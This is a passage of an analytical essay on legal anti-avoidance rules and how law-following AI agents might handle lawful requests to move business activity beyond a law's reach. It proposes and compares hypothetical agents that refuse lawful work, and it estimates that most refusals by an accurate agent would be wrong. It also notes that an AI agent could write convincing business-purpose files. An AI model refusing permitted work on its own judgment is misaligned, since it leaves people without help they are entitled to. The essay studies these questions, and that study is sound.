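Some laws prevent avoidance regardless of the parties' purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), known as Rome I, generally lets the parties to a contract choose its law. Article 3(3) limits that choice when everything else about the contract is in one country. If two firms in Lyon sign a contract for work in Lyon and choose Nevada law, Nevada law governs the contract, but the French rules that parties cannot contract out of still apply.

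Article 9 covers "overriding mandatory provisions", which are rules that a country regards as crucial to its political, social or economic organisation. A court applies its own country's overriding mandatory provisions whatever law the parties chose. It may also apply those of the country where the parties have to perform the contract, if those provisions make performance unlawful.

The EU AI Act similarly covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU, a rule lawmakers wrote partly to prevent circumvention. It would apply to a contractor that uses AI to score loan applications for a bank in Milan, even if the contractor had 200 employees in Dubai and excellent business reasons for being there.

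| Rule | Does purpose matter? | Does it matter what really moved? |
|---|---|---|
| American economic substance doctrine | Yes | Yes |
| EU general rule on tax avoidance | Yes | Yes |
| *Fraude à la loi* | Yes | Mainly as evidence of purpose |
| Rome I, Article 3(3) | No | Yes, at least one relevant fact must be elsewhere |
| Rome I, Article 9 | No | No |
| AI Act on output from abroad | No | No |

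### Purpose and substance

Courts that look for avoidance directly therefore ask much the same two questions: whether the person had a purpose beyond escaping the law, and whether anything real moved, such as staff, property or a home. A letterbox company that exists only to escape a law fails both tests. Courts have trouble answering each question, and they find it hardest to decide cases that pass one test and fail the other.

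People usually have several purposes, and they control most of the evidence about them. Liberty Global made its case easier to decide by admitting that it had no purpose other than avoiding tax. Another company could keep a file of business reasons, and an AI agent could write a convincing one in seconds.

It is also unclear how much of a business has to move for the move to count as real. The United States has a numerical rule for American groups that put themselves under a new foreign parent. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent, the United States keeps taxing it as an American company, unless the group has at least a quarter of its staff, assets and income in the new country. A group with 1,000 employees would need 250 there. The threshold is easy to check, but a group with 240 may have moved just as genuinely.

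AI makes the *Cadbury* signs less useful. A subsidiary could use software on rented servers to score thousands of loan applications a day without premises, staff or equipment of its own, so it would look like a letterbox company despite doing real work. But if courts accepted the software as substance, a firm could set up a "real" business abroad in an afternoon.

The legislature's intention can also be unclear, and American courts still disagree about when the economic substance doctrine applies. The US Tax Court held in 2025 that judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before they apply its two-part test. On 17 August 2026, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, although three of its twelve judges voted to do so. Judge Eid, who dissented in the case, thought the majority had given the government a "blank check" to attack any transaction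 it disliked.

Rules without a purpose test also have gaps. In 2016 the English Court of Appeal considered interest-rate contracts in which a Portuguese bank and Portuguese public transport companies had chosen English law. The transport companies relied on a Portuguese rule that parties could not contract out of. The court held that an earlier version of Article 3(3) did not preserve that rule, because the contracts had enough international elements, including standard international forms and matching deals with foreign banks. An AI agent that drafts contracts could easily add such elements.

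### When a law-following AI would help

Anti-avoidance rules often leave an arrangement lawful and only remove its benefit. Gregory, for example, committed no crime by forming Averill. A law-following AI could have drawn up the company's papers, but it should have refused to file a similar tax return for anyone else after the court ruled against her.

How much avoidance an agent helps with also depends on how it interprets the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists the method of interpretation among the choices designers have to make. An agent that followed the wording of the tax code would have approved Project Soy, while one that looked for its purpose probably would not have.

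O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to refuse illegal actions, and much avoidance is legal under any reading. Developers could give their agents one of three dispositions towards it:

- A *lawful-help agent* assists with anything the applicable law permits.
- An *anti-avoidance agent* also refuses to set up an arrangement that a court would probably disregard under an anti-avoidance rule.
- A *protective agent* refuses to help move an activity out of reach of a law that supports collective human control, even if the move is real and lawful, when the people whom the law protects stay behind.

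*Legal Alignment* describes compliance with law as a "lower bound", so a developer could add the protective agent's commitment without contradicting the idea of legal alignment.

Lawyers have long faced the same choice. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, a lawyer may not help a client do something the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, but may explain the legal consequences of any plan, including a criminal one. The official comment distinguishes analysing a questionable plan from recommending ways to commit a crime with impunity. Lawyers may also raise moral objections and may usually withdraw if they find the client's plan repugnant.

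This standard is closest to the lawful-help agent, though it is looser in one respect. Skipping a legally required human check may be only a civil violation, which the ban on assisting crime and fraud does not cover but a law-following AI would still refuse.

### Four requests

Suppose each agent receives the following four requests. All the plans they describe are lawful where the principal lives, but a court there might disregard some of the plans.

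The first comes from a manufacturer that wants to move its headquarters to a country with lower taxes. The board and 30 staff will move, and the factory will stay. All three agents could help, though the protective agent could do so only if its developer had left ordinary taxes off its list of protections. One could argue for including them, since taxes pay for everything else a legislature does, but the agent would then refuse a lot of normal business planning. The anti-avoidance agent would check that the managers really would run the company from the new office, and would warn the manufacturer if a numerical rule like the American one applied.

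The second request comes from an employer in State A, where the law requires a human to review any dismissal "decided in A". The employer wants to set up a subsidiary in State B, with no staff, that would make the decisions by software. An employer probably could not avoid California's law on dismissals this way, but could avoid a badly drafted law. The lawful-help agent would set up the subsidiary. The anti-avoidance agent would refuse if A's courts had a doctrine like *fraude à la loi*, which many common-law countries lack outside tax. If the employer hired twelve managers in B to run the software, this agent would probably help, even though the workers in A would still have lost their human review. The protective agent would refuse with or without the managers. It would help if the employer closed its business in A and opened one in B, because no workers in A would then be subject to the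 software.

The third request comes from a newspaper editor in a country that licenses newspapers and refuses licences to critics. She wants to register the publisher abroad while her reporters stay at home and write under false names. The lawful-help agent would assist. The anti-avoidance agent might refuse, because only the registration would move and its purpose is to escape the licensing law. The protective agent would help, because it would see censorship as an obstacle to collective control. The anti-avoidance agent would be more likely to help if her staff left too, as the founders of the Russian news site Meduza did when they set it up in Latvia in 2014. Russia later made it an offence to take part in Meduza's work, so an agent that applied Russian law would now refuse to help a reporter in Moscow work for the site, whichever of the three dispositions it had.

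The fourth request comes from a clinic that wants to send patients to a neighbouring country for a treatment that is illegal at home. The patients really travel, so the anti-avoidance agent has no objection. The protective agent would probably help too, since the patients themselves leave the law's reach and bear the consequences. All three agents would have to respect any limits the home country sets on referrals. An Irish law of 1995, for example, let doctors give women information about abortion clinics abroad but not make appointments for them, and an agent working for an Irish doctor at the time would have had to follow the same rule.

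| Request | Lawful-help agent | Anti-avoidance agent | Protective agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a headquarters, with its managers, for lower tax | Helps | Helps | Helps, unless taxes count as a protection |
| Have a subsidiary without staff decide dismissals | Helps | Refuses if A has a suitable rule | Refuses |
| Register a newspaper abroad and keep the reporters at home | Helps | May refuse | Helps |
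| Send patients where a treatment is legal | Helps within the limits on referrals | Helps within the limits on referrals | Probably helps within the limits on referrals |

The anti-avoidance agent does worst on the newspaper case, because the purpose-and-substance test does not distinguish good laws from bad ones. The protective agent gives better answers on the newspaper and dismissal cases, but only because somebody has already decided that human review is a protection and newspaper licensing is not. The government that requires the license would disagree, probably by saying that its law protects elections from foreign influence.

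### Leaving as a check on government

The ability to leave limits what governments can do to people. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The Bauffremont case shows the harm that can result when courts obstruct that right. The princess wanted to end a marriage that French law did not let her end, and France allowed divorce again in 1884, six years after the court ruled against her.

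Voters sometimes want to be free to avoid their own laws by going abroad. In 1992 Ireland's attorney general obtained a court order to stop a 14-year-old rape victim from travelling to England for an abortion, but the Supreme Court lifted it. That November Irish voters added the freedom to travel for an abortion to the constitution, while keeping the ban on most abortions at home. Italy did the opposite in 2024 and made it a crime for its citizens to use a surrogate mother abroad. An AI agent that applied Italian law to an Italian couple would have to refuse to arrange a surrogacy for them in California.

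These examples concern people who move themselves. The covenant does not give companies a right to leave, and an employer that sends its dismissal decisions abroad leaves its workers where they were. A protective agent could therefore refuse to help only with moves by organisations that leave the affected people behind. Some of the moves organisations make are valuable too, as with the newspaper, and a firm's threat to leave can restrain a government that is taking bribes or seizing property. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that easy exit also has a drawback, because those who leave stop pressing for improvement. Executives who can escape a bad law have less reason to help repeal it for everyone else.

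### Judging purpose at scale

An AI agent is likely to misjudge purpose more often than a court, because a court can question witnesses and read internal emails, while an agent may have only the principal's explanation. The agent is more likely to refuse an honest manager who writes that the move will save tax than a dishonest one who writes about access to talent.

Even an accurate agent would wrongly refuse many requests if few were improper. Suppose 1,000 firms ask for help with relocation, and 50 of them want to strip protections from people who will stay behind. An agent that catches 80% of these and wrongly refuses 10% of the others would turn away 40 firms correctly and 95 wrongly, so about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes.

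The agent could avoid some of this by relying on facts instead of motives, as Article 9 of Rome I and the AI Act do. For the dismissals, it would need to know only that the workers are in A, that A requires a human review, and that the plan would remove that review. It could also explain its concern and ask for more information before refusing.

### Who decides what counts as a protection

A protective agent needs a list of the laws that support collective human control, and the developer would probably write it. A company in San Francisco could then decide whether a French firm gets the agent's help in restructuring to avoid having a works council, the elected body that represents its staff. The developer might also be considering a move itself. If OpenAI's executives had asked a protective agent built by OpenAI to plan the company's reported departure from California, OpenAI's own list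 would have affected whether the agent helped.

Individual lawyers can turn clients away without much harm because there are usually other lawyers. English barristers, under their "cab-rank rule", must generally take any case in their field if they are available and the fee is proper, so that unpopular clients can find representation. If a few frontier providers gave all their agents the same list, a refusal would be closer to the whole profession turning a client away.

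Legislatures have a better claim to write the list. State A could pass a law saying that a decision about a worker in A counts as made in A, wherever the software runs. A lawful-help agent would then refuse the employer's plan, and the developer would not need to judge the plan's purpose. But the fix might take years, as it did with Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, and the workers would have no protection until then. A narrow, published list could fill that gap for a few protections that most legislatures recognise, such as human review of dismissals.

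### What a refusal achieves

A firm whose agent refuses to help it relocate could switch to another model. It could also hire lawyers or accountants, who have long been good at planning relocations, so a refusal would probably cost a large firm little more than a consultant's fee. Small firms would be affected more, because they rely on the AI to replace advisers they cannot afford.

Refusing to explain the law would be worse. A union lawyer who asks whether A's dismissal rule covers decisions made abroad needs the same answer as the employer, and so does a legislator who wants to close the gap. Lawyers may explain legal consequences freely, and that rule seems right for AI too, even though a clear explanation of a gap gives a principal most of what it needs to exploit that gap.

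A protective agent would have more effect by refusing to do the relocated work than by refusing to help plan the move. The employer can buy a plan once from a law firm, but it needs software in B to make dismissals every week. If the agents there refused to dismiss workers in A without a human check, the subsidiary would save the employer nothing unless the employer found a model that would do it.
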